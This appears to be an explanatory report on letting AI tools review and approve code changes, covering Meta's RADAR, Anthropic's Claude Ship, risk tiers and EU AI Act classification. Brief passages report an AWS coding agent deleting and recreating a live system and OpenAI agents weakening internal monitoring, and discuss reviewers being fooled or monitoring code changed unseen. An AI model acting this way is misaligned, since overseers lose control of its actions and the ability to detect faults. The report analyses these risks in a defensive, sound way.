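RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from people. Others come from codemods, which are programs that make the same edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function call. A third source is RACER, an AI agent that follows "runbooks", or saved prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting code that no longer runs. Each source has its own rules:

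| Source of the change | What RADAR requires | Risk-score limit |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Meta vets the codemod once, and nothing reviews its individual changes | None |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Meta vets the set-up, and an AI reviews each change | Safest 20% |
| RACER runbook on a trusted list | A clean record, and an AI review of each change | Safest 50% |
| Any other RACER runbook | The same | Safest 20% |
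| Person | A suitable role and on-call duty, and an AI review of each change | Safest 5% by default |

To have a clean record, a runbook must go 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in a live service). It must also have a low revert rate, few rejections by human reviewers, and enough merged changes to judge it by. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also bars runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that no AI alters the testing machinery without human oversight.

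The next filter excludes certain code, however simple the edit is. A person must review changes to open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US law on controls over companies' financial reporting. RADAR also checks changes that people write against lists of forbidden phrases and files. It doesn't accept unfinished work or changes a reviewer has already rejected, and interns must wait 60 days before using it.

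The next check is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta originally built it to decide which changes could still go in during a code freeze, when teams normally stop merging. RADAR compares the score with a percentile limit, so a limit at the 5th percentile admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest estimated risk. People face the strictest limit because they could be changing almost anything, whereas a runbook does one narrow job and has a track record. Organisations within Meta can set their own limits, and one has set such a loose limit for bots that the score filters out almost nothing, which leaves the decision to the AI reviewer.

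That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Safe edits include formatting, comments, extra tests, dead code removal, and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Risk signals include logic errors, security holes, slow code, and large structural changes, and a single one sends the whole change to a person. The model must also rate its confidence in its verdict at least 8 out of 10. Because this is the model's own rating, an 8 doesn't mean that eight in ten such verdicts are right. A team that copied the rule would need to check how often changes rated 8 turn out to be faulty.

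The automated tests and other CI checks must also be in an acceptable state. Each runbook has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes, which limits how much damage one bad prompt can do before somebody notices. An approved change from a bot waits for a set time before it merges. A person can reject it during that delay, but nobody is required to review it.

Human-written changes can go through two checks. If a change passes the first, called Verification, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the stricter second check, no colleague has to review it. Only 26.31% of changes recently passed Verification, so people still reviewed most changes before they were merged.

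### What Meta's results show

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes at Meta.

These figures look excellent, but RADAR picks changes because they seem safe, so they should cause fewer incidents however good or bad the review is. Adams and colleagues give an example of how well the risk score can sort: it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose Meta merges 100,000 changes and 100 of them cause an incident:

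| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 4.4 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

The unflagged changes cause incidents at 44% of the average rate (0.4 / 0.9) and at about one fourteenth of the rate for flagged changes. The sorting alone produces this difference, before RADAR's AI reviewer analyzes the code.

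The other filters could greatly widen the gap. Suppose they leave RADAR with 50,000 changes that are each a tenth as risky as the average unflagged change, a figure invented for illustration. Those changes would cause about two incidents, and the other 50,000 would cause about 98. RADAR's incident rate would then be one forty-fourth of the rate for other changes, close to what Meta reports, even if its AI reviewer never caught anything.

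RADAR's job is mostly to find safe changes, and a low incident rate shows that the changes it found were safe. But a team deciding whether to drop human review also needs to know whether human review would have made those changes safer.

The gap between the two results also suggests that much of the difference between RADAR's changes and the rest comes from how the changes were selected. Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, and the incident rate is where the two groups differ most. The rate of reverts, which engineers sometimes make just as a precaution, differs only by a factor of three.

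Codemods may also account for much of the low incident rate. RACER merged only about 3,000 changes a week, while RADAR reviewed up to 25,000 a day, so most of RADAR's changes must have come from codemods and people. Adams and colleagues do not break the results down by source. If fixed-rule codemods produced a large share of the changes, the low incident rate is weak evidence that a language model can be trusted to approve changes, because no language model reviewed those changes.

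A smaller problem is that the paper calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes RADAR merged, dividing by those alone would raise the revert figure from one third to about 54% and the incident figure from one fiftieth to about one thirty-first, though both would still be low.

The score may also depend on the human reviews it is helping to replace. Meta presumably trained it on past changes, most of which a person had reviewed. If reviewers were always very careful with login code, login changes would have caused few incidents, and they might be scored as safe even though they would be dangerous without that care. This is a good reason to exclude sensitive code by a fixed rule rather than rely on the score alone.

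Adams and colleagues answer the selection objection only in a footnote. Domain experts examined every incident caused by a change RADAR had reviewed, and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This addresses the right question, and the finding is somewhat reassuring because hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot than they were.

How reassuring this result is depends on the number of incidents, which the paper doesn't give. By the formula for failure-free trials, a finding that human reviewers would have caught none of 29 incidents would be compatible with their catching up to 10% of such incidents. With only five incidents, that limit would rise to 45%. The experts also knew which system they were judging. Meta could make the exercise much stronger by mixing in incidents from human-reviewed changes and not telling the experts which were which. Even then,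 it would cover only faults serious enough to become incidents.

### Loosening the threshold

During the rollout, Meta raised a risk-score limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th. RADAR's approval rate was then 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the higher limit let more changes through without reducing safety, but they don't report the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

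The safety claim is harder to assess because the revert and incident rates pool all 535,290 changes, including those from before the limit moved. Suppose the newly admitted changes make up a tenth of the total and cause incidents at five times the rate of the rest. The overall rate would be only 1.4 times what it was (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), so a reported figure of one fiftieth could be up from one seventieth. A team that loosens a threshold should count the newly admitted changes separately.

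Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. Their other estimate, a 35% fall in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review, is mathematically possible. Simple changes would probably have closed sooner than difficult ones under human review as well.

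### Claude Ship

In March 2026, Anthropic described approval as a decision for people, and its Code Review product still only reports findings. Claude Ship, announced on 23 November 2026, combines Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. Claude Approvals can approve changes. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts between edits and responds to review comments, but it cannot approve or merge anything.

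Claude Approvals follows a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in the repository. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person's sign-off in particular situations. The policy can base the decision on Code Review's findings or on classifiers that the team describes in its own words. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that with a suitable policy and GitHub's auto-merge feature turned on, a proposed change can be merged without human involvement.

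A plain-language policy is easy to write, but a model has to interpret it. If the dashboard's policy requires a person to approve "anything that affects revenue figures", the model must recognise that an edit to a date filter affects them. Claude Ship works with GitHub's existing branch rules, so the team can put its most important exclusions there, where the model can't override them by misreading the policy.

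Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The company recommends that most customers begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would have decided but doesn't approve anything.

Observation takes longer than a team might expect. Suppose five of the dashboard's changes each week would qualify, and a colleague reviews all of them anyway. After 12 weeks without a serious objection to any of the 60, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such changes contain a fault the colleague would have caught. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take more than a year. The colleague should review each change before seeing the tool's decision, or the comparison partly measures agreement with the tool.

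### What still goes to a person at Anthropic

Anthropic's own Claude Code team has let low-risk changes merge without human approval. It explained its process in October, in a post summarised in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and a classifier assigns each change to one of three levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only staff can see, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated code and security reviews pass |
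| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caches, the automatic updater, system prompts (the product's standing instructions to its model) | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still require human review when the first has rated the change low-risk. Any open finding from the code review or the security review blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the discussion and gives a reason.

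Requiring one approval may not ensure that a second person reviews a change. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. Customers must also decide whether the author's approval is enough. Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, notes that an organisation's policy can specify whether the author counts towards the required approvals. If the author counts, a medium-risk change needs no second person. When an agent has written the code, the "author" may be the colleague who requested it, and that colleague's reading is then the only human check. A team that wants an independent human review should not count the author's approval.

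Willison reported in July that the team still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code manually but relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Elsewhere at Anthropic, the approval process was more conservative, at least as described in August by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton described engineers as "owning final approval".

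### Twice the changes, fewer reverts?

Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic attributes this to a broader process that includes Claude's review, so the improvement can't be credited to the review alone.

A team could get similar numbers just by making its changes smaller. A team that merges 100 changes a week and reverts five could split the same work into 200 changes with the same five faults. It would then merge twice as many changes and revert 2.5% of them instead of 5%, though the code would be no better. Claude Code's developers almost certainly did produce more work too, but the two percentages aren't enough to separate that from the effect of smaller changes.

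The number of reverts matters as well as the share, because each fault can affect users. If merges doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, the team would revert 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, by the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. Incidents grew roughly in line with the volume, so customers had more of them even though the changes were no riskier than before.

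One result in Anthropic's post is a reason not to treat a clean AI review as proof of clean code. On one internal project, an AI reviewer and an AI author went through more than 50 rounds of comments and repairs overnight. When the team traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% had been there since the first review. Each round found a few more old problems that earlier rounds had missed.

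The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of changes that passed after a single round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds could mean that first reviews improved or that the reviewer raised fewer issues. To tell these apart, the team runs the reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and tracks how many of those faults the reviewer finds.

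### The conditions these systems share

Meta and Anthropic built their systems separately, but they attach similar conditions to autonomous approval:

| Condition | Meta's RADAR | Anthropic's Claude Code team |
|---|---|---|
| Some code always goes to a person | Financial-reporting code, open-source code, barred files | The riskiest code and certain sensitive areas |
| Several different checks must all pass | Fixed rules, risk score, AI review, tests | AI review, security review, tests, risk classifiers |
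| Approval applies to the code that will be merged | Only the latest version qualifies | Checks run again just before the merge |
| The tool has to earn a wider role | 60-day record for each runbook | Daily test on past faults |
| The team can find and undo mistakes quickly | Staged release, monitoring, rollback | Release to staff first, then in stages; switches to turn features off |
| Something stops a run of bad approvals | Daily caps; Meta can pause a source | No automatic brake yet |

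The first condition holds only if the author cannot rewrite the rules. Claude Approvals therefore requires its policy file to be on the repository's default branch. Greptile, a competing review tool, reads its policy from the branch that the change will merge into, and it withdraws its approval when the author adds new code. However, it can still approve a change when a colleague has requested changes, so the team has to enforce that objection through the repository's own merge rules.

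Adding another check helps only if it catches faults the others miss, and language models miss some of the same faults. Meta's fixed rules and automated tests help because they do not rely on a language model to assess the code.

A gradual start is common among smaller vendors too. cubic, another review tool, has a "shadow" setting that shows what it would approve. Its vendor advises teams to add rules excluding sensitive files from automatic approval before they switch to live approvals. The vendor also suggests that a team might turn on live approval much sooner for documentation than for payments or login code.

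Anthropic's Claude Code team watches its revert and incident rates, and a change's author and an on-call engineer can roll it back. But nothing yet tightens the approval rules automatically if those rates rise, which is a real gap. The team's engineers want such a mechanism before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. That order seems right, because an automated system can approve many bad changes before a person realizes something is wrong.

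The dashboard could meet all these conditions with a narrow policy. The tool might approve changes to help text and chart colours, while a person still reviews calculations, access permissions, dependency files and the policy itself. The pump's developers could perhaps let the tool approve changes to their internal documentation. The pump's control software fails the condition about undoing mistakes, because reverting the code can't undo a dose already given, and meeting the other conditions doesn't make up for that.

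### What a randomised comparison would add

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Meta could measure what human review adds by sending a random half of the changes that pass every filter to a human reviewer. Before review, the two halves would differ only by chance, so selection could not explain a difference in incidents. The reviewed half must include the changes that reviewers reject or correct, because those contain the faults that review catches.

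In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides whether the agent may run a command, which is otherwise the developer's decision. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports on a controlled experiment by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid professional testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. These percentages don't carry over to code review, because clicking through permission prompts is a different task from reviewing a code change. The experiment does suggest that the human check a tool replaces may have been weak, and that a company can measure this before deciding whether to let the tool approve changes.

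Incidents are rare, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose one in 10,000 of the changes RADAR would approve causes an incident with human review, and two in 10,000 do without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each half of the experiment. RADAR could approve that many in about a month at its peak rate. Reverts are probably more common, so they would need a smaller sample. If human review reduced them from 1.3% of changes to 1%, about 20,000 changes in each half would be enough.

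The larger experiment would require people to review 235,000 changes that Meta had automated to spare them that work. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 39,000 hours. But Meta would learn how many hours of human review it takes to prevent one incident. In this example, the reviewers prevent about 24 incidents, at roughly 1,700 hours each. Meta might reasonably decide that this is too much time to spend avoiding a brief outage on an internal page, while a pump manufacturer would spend it to avoid an overdose.

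## What makes a developer tool high-risk?

Letting an AI reviewer approve code on its own makes it riskier, and the added risk is easy to notice because someone has to turn the feature on. Other changes can make a failure just as serious, and several of them don't involve changing the tool.

### A check disappears

A reviewer matters more once a team drops another check because of it. The invented miss rates used earlier, in which the AI, the human reviewer and the automated tests all struggle with the same hard faults, give an idea of how much more. The last column shows what would get through if the AI reviewer silently stopped finding anything, perhaps after a bad update:

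| Checks besides the AI reviewer | Serious faults missed while the AI works | Serious faults missed if the AI silently stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer and tests | 15% | 22.5% |
| Tests only | 20% | 30% |
| Human reviewer only | 29% | 50% |
| None | 40% | 100% |

In the middle column, the team missed 22.5% of serious faults before it had the tool and misses 20% after replacing the human reviewer with the AI. But a breakdown of the tool now adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate instead of 7 or 8, and would add 60 if there were no other checks. The team therefore needs better evidence that the tool works and keeps working, even though the average has improved.

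On the sales dashboard, the check that disappears might be a nightly job that compares the page's totals with the accounting system. The job often fails for mundane reasons and has found nothing since the AI reviewer was introduced, so somebody deletes it. The reviewer itself hasn't changed, but if it then misses an error that inflates the figures by 3%, nothing else is likely to catch it.

### Power over a running system

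Unlike a tool that only comments, one that can restart servers, change live settings or delete files can take a service down, because its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage of this kind in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight, and it chose to delete and rebuild a system. The outage lasted 13 hours. The AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and no rule required a colleague to review their changes. AWS added such safeguards afterwards. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. One of its unnamed sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in TechRadar's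 *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, a misconfigured role (the set of permissions that a person or program works with). It wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It added that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

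The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because the role gave too much access and the agent used it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system, though nobody outside the company can tell whether an engineer would have chosen to. But a person about to delete a live service has a chance to stop and ask a colleague, and the engineers had removed that chance by letting the agent work alone.

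For rating a tool, the misconfigured role matters more than the dispute about blame. Customers can manage without Cost Explorer for half a day, as they can with the sales dashboard. If the role had covered a database of customer records, the same decision might have destroyed data that nobody could rebuild. A team should therefore rate a tool by everything its permissions allow, not by what people usually ask it to do.

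Kiro is a coding agent, but AI code review tools can gain similar powers when people add small conveniences. A vendor might add a button that applies a suggested fix and releases it, or an engineer might let the tool restart a failed release at night. These changes save a few minutes, but they also let the tool act on a system that people are using.

### Dangerous code

Harmless code can become dangerous when it is reused, and this danger is easier to overlook than the obvious danger of infusion pump code, the example used throughout.

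Suppose the dashboard's programmers write a library that converts and rounds quantities, and the pump's developers later use it to display doses. The AI reviewer still comments on the dashboard team's changes to the library, and that team believes it is working on a sales page. A rounding error that would barely matter on a revenue chart now shows a nurse the wrong dose.

The pump's developers have the main duty to treat the library as pump software and test each version before they adopt it. The library's owners can help by checking a few times a year which programs import their code. If any of those programs is dangerous, either the reviewer's risk rating has to go up or the pump team has to keep its own copy of the library and review changes to it separately.

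### One tool for everybody

Large companies often run one AI reviewer for all their teams. Suppose instead that 200 teams each run their own, and any update has a 1% chance of making a reviewer stop detecting missing permission checks. A round of updates then affects two teams on average. If all 200 teams share one reviewer, the average is the same, but each update has a 1% chance of affecting every team at once. If that happens, no unaffected team is left to notice that its results look different.

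A shared reviewer also helps attackers, since a phrase that fools it in one repository will probably fool it in others. CodeRabbit's private key was an extreme case, because anyone who held it could alter the code of a great many customers.

A company can also justify spending more on evidence when many teams share a tool. In the figures used earlier, the reviewer saves the dashboard team about $7,500 a year. If 200 similar teams rely on the same tool and it stops working without anyone noticing, the company loses about $1.5 million a year. Reviewing 3,000 planted faults at $20 each would cost $60,000, which is far more than the dashboard team's savings would justify but reasonable for the whole company. Whoever runs the shared tool should therefore rate it by both the total harm across all its users and the most dangerous single repository it serves. Giving each update to a few teams first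 limits the damage, if somebody checks those teams' results before the rest get it.

### Code that trains or monitors AI

Most software faults stop doing harm once somebody reverts the change, but the effects of a fault in the code that trains a model can remain in the model. If a programmer accidentally flips a sign in the code that scores a model's answers during training, worse answers earn higher scores. The program runs without crashing but produces a model that has learned the wrong thing, and correcting the sign doesn't fix that model. The developers have to notice the odd behaviour, trace it to its cause and train the model again, which is very expensive for a large model.

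Ordinary faults in the software around a model can also change what the whole system does. Khlaaf cites research on autonomous machines in which an arithmetic error, a "not a number" value, caused uncontrolled acceleration.

Monitoring code needs even more care, since a fault there hides other faults. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An AI reviewer could miss a change like that, particularly if the description presents it as cleanup. The reviewer might also run on the same model that the code monitors, in which case its approval is not independent. A person should approve every change to monitoring code, just as Meta excludes its testing systems from RADAR's automatic approvals.

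### When EU law changes the category

In the European Union, "high-risk" is also a legal category. The EU's AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, among other things. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure.

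The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and postponed its main duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Companies still have little guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

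**Safety components.** Under the amended text, a safety component is a part of a product, or of an AI system, that exists to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The maker may describe its purpose as efficiency, but a failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide, so it counts. (That article predates the July amendment, which kept the test based on failure.)

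An AI program that runs inside the infusion pump and stops dangerous flow rates would be a safety component. The AI reviewer that checks the pump's code most likely would not be, because it runs on the developer's server and no part of it goes into the pump. The wording leaves some doubt, since the exception for dangerous failures refers to AI "systems" in general. A manufacturer that wants a tool to approve pump code by itself should ask a lawyer. Medical device rules apply to the pump either way.

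**Employment.** The dashboard's reviewer is more likely to fall into the legal high-risk category. Its logs record the comments on each change and what the author did about them. Suppose a manager exports the logs, has the tool rank the programmers by serious faults per change, and uses the ranking to decide promotions. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, an analysis by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that the employment category covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate people's performance at work. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

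The law could therefore treat the tool that reviews the sales page's code as high-risk, but not the one that reviews the pump's. This is because the Act protects people's rights as well as their safety, and a ranking like this can lead to someone losing their job. The ranking would also be unfair, because a tool that raises more false alarms on complicated code would give lower ranks to the developers who take on the hardest work.

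**Narrow and preparatory tasks.** The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* sets out the four grounds:

- The AI performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
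- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

A company that relies on one of these exemptions must document its reasoning and register the system. An ordinary code reviewer needs no exemption because reviewing code is not on the list.

The exemption does not cover the manager's ranking, because it never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated analysis of somebody's performance at work. Adding a person would not change this, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. At most, it can help show that the task is narrow or preparatory. Under the FDA's approach, by contrast, a qualified person's check can lower the rating. Splitting up the work would make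 no difference either. If the reviewer supplies the findings and a second model turns them into appraisals, the European Commission would treat the two as one system.

The company may then have to meet the duties instead of the vendor. The European Commission notes that anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the obligations of its provider. The original vendor must normally cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company can prevent this by stating in the dashboard's specification that nobody may use review data to evaluate individuals and that only the owner and the deputy can open the logs. Totals for a whole repository are probably safe, although on a team of two they still identify people.

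### Rating a use, not a tool

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model in the abstract, because it has too many possible uses. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within a defined "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general.

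Her description of a use covers the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise, groups protected by discrimination law, and the assets at stake. Assessors have to go through every category, even those where they expect no risk. She also wants them to specify the role of the person "in the loop", which can range from "corrective" to "warm body". The latter would describe a colleague who approves changes without reading them.

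Khlaaf's framework multiplies the severity of each hazard by its probability, but she considers determining how likely an AI system is to fail an open problem. The following procedure therefore uses severity but replaces probability with a question the team can answer: would anything else catch the failure?

1. Write down the use in a sentence or two: which code, what the tool's permissions allow, and what work people skip because of it.
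2. Name the worst harm that could foreseeably follow if the tool makes a mistake, stops working or falls into an attacker's hands. Include every repository it serves and every program that uses their output.
3. Name the independent check that would stop that harm. If nobody can name one, or if it depends on the tool, there isn't one.
4. Find the result in the table below.
5. Ask separately whether the use falls into a legal category.

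| | An independent check would catch the failure | No such check |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is small and reversible** | Basic boundaries | Boundaries and a measured miss rate |
| **Harm is serious or permanent** | Boundaries and evidence that the check works | Strict assurance, or a safer use |

Strict assurance here means what the pump team would need before it stopped checking units by eye: a narrow written requirement, enough planted faults to test whether the tool meets it, a fixed version of the tool, and a full retest after every change. If a tool's uses fall in more than one cell, the team should either apply the strictest result to all of them or split the tool into separate installations with separate permissions.

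### Five tools

| Tool and use | Worst harm | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment-only reviewer on the dashboard | Wrong figures for a quarter | A colleague reads every change, and the tests run | Basic boundaries |
| Test generator for the dashboard | Tests that pass on faulty code | A person confirms the expected answers | Basic boundaries |
| Security gate on a page with customers' records | Somebody copies the records | A scanner, but only for known patterns | Strict assurance for everything else, or a person reviews it |
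| Automatic approver for help text and chart colours | A misleading label for a day or two | None before the merge | Boundaries and a measured miss rate |
| Comment-only reviewer of pump software | A fatal overdose | Engineers search every change in full | Boundaries and evidence that the engineers find faults |

The test generator's rating is the least stable, because a generated test can repeat the mistake in the code. This does little harm if somebody works out the right answers separately. If the team stops doing that, it loses its check on the generator and possibly on the AI reviewer too, since the tests are supposed to catch what the reviewer misses. The team can measure the problem by breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and counting how often the generated tests catch the error.

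The security gate can only stop changes, but it still creates risk because people come to rely on it. Once the security engineers believe that it blocks anything dangerous, they stop reading changes themselves, and a missing permission check that the gate overlooks gets through. Conventional scanners seldom find such faults because they have no information about who is supposed to see which page. The easiest fix is to have a person review all changes to logins and permissions, which moves the gate into a lower-risk category.

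The approver's result depends on what "help text" includes. If the same folder also explains how to dispute a bill, a wrong sentence could cost a customer money, and the worst harm is larger than the table shows.

The AI tool that only comments on changes to pump software gets a fairly mild risk rating, considering how dangerous that software can be, but the rating holds only while engineers search every change for defects themselves. The manufacturer should therefore put more effort into testing the engineers than the tool.

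### Changes that nobody notices

A team may rate its reviewer correctly in January and have the wrong rating by December, without anybody making a decision that looked important. Suppose that on the dashboard:

- In February, colleagues start merging small changes as soon as the AI has no comments.
- In May, the sales department begins to pay commission from the page's figures.
- In July, an administrator lets the tool approve changes to help text.
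- In September, somebody widens that permission to a whole folder, which also contains the exchange rates.
- In November, the factory that makes the pumps copies the set-up for the program that tests them.

Five people made these changes, each for a sensible reason, and most of them had never seen the specification. If each change doubles the expected loss, all five together multiply it by 32, but anyone who compares the tool only with how it was one step earlier sees just a doubling. So the owner should always compare the current use with the original specification, not with last month's use.

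Some of these changes leave a trace in the settings, and a team can have the system send an alert. Others happen only in people's habits, or in another department, and the owner has to go looking for them:

| What should trigger a new rating | How the owner can find out |
|---|---|
| The tool gains a permission, or its approvals start to count | An automatic alert when somebody edits the key or the merge rules |
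| Somebody removes a test, a scanner or a required reviewer | The specification names each check, and removing one needs the owner's consent |
| Another team installs the tool or copies its set-up | A central list of installations |
| People or programs find a new use for the code's output | A search for programs that import the code, and a question to other departments twice a year |
| Colleagues read less | The share of changes merged within minutes, and of human comments on lines the AI did not flag |
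| Somebody asks for review data about individuals | The request goes to the owner, because only the owner can open the logs |
| A fault gets past the tool and somebody catches it by luck | A short note after every near miss |

Smaller changes or cleaner code could also produce this pattern in the figures on reading. A sudden shift in both is still worth asking about, and planting a fault on the dashboard once or twice a year would give a firmer answer.

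### Do risk tiers save attention or hide problems?

The argument for sorting tools into tiers is that time to assess them is limited. Suppose a company has 40 AI developer tools, four of which could do serious harm, and one engineer with 400 hours a year to assess them. If the engineer divides the time equally, each tool gets 10 hours, which is too much for a tool that reviews help text and far too little for one that could do serious harm. If the 36 low-risk tools get an hour each, the other four get 91 hours each.

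Lawmakers have reasoned the same way. The European Commission explains that the Annex III list is limited to spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden, and the European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component because the old one risked covering too much. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), rating a system too high leads to needless expense and slower innovation. People who have to fill in the same long form for every trivial tool may also learn to do it without thinking, and then do the same for a dangerous one.

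The argument against relying on risk labels is that a team that wants to use a tool benefits from calling it low-risk, because the label saves the team work. An internal tool also has no outside customers to complain when it goes wrong. On this view, companies learn that a label was wrong only when something breaks. The AWS outages fit this pattern, since the requirement for peer review came after them.

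A team should rely on learning from failures only if it has first made sure that they will do little harm. Amazon could fairly say that its outage shows a low tier working as intended, since it did little harm, hardly anyone noticed, and the company fixed the cause. But by Amazon's own account, the access controls that should have limited the harm were misconfigured, so the outage may have stayed small partly by luck.

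The European Commission warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the vendor's examples and marketing promote a high-risk use. A company can apply the same principle internally by rating a tool's risk according to how people use it, even if its specification describes a different use.

It can also check the labels. In the example, suppose that two of the 36 tools rated low-risk belong in the higher group. If the engineer picks 12 of the 36 at random each year and spends four more hours on each, the chance of finding at least one of the two is about 56%. This takes 48 hours and leaves 79 for each of the four tools already known to be dangerous, instead of 91. That seems worthwhile, particularly because finding one wrong label often leads to finding others made for the same reason. The engineer must not belong to the tool's team,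 and must watch how people use the tool as well as read the form.
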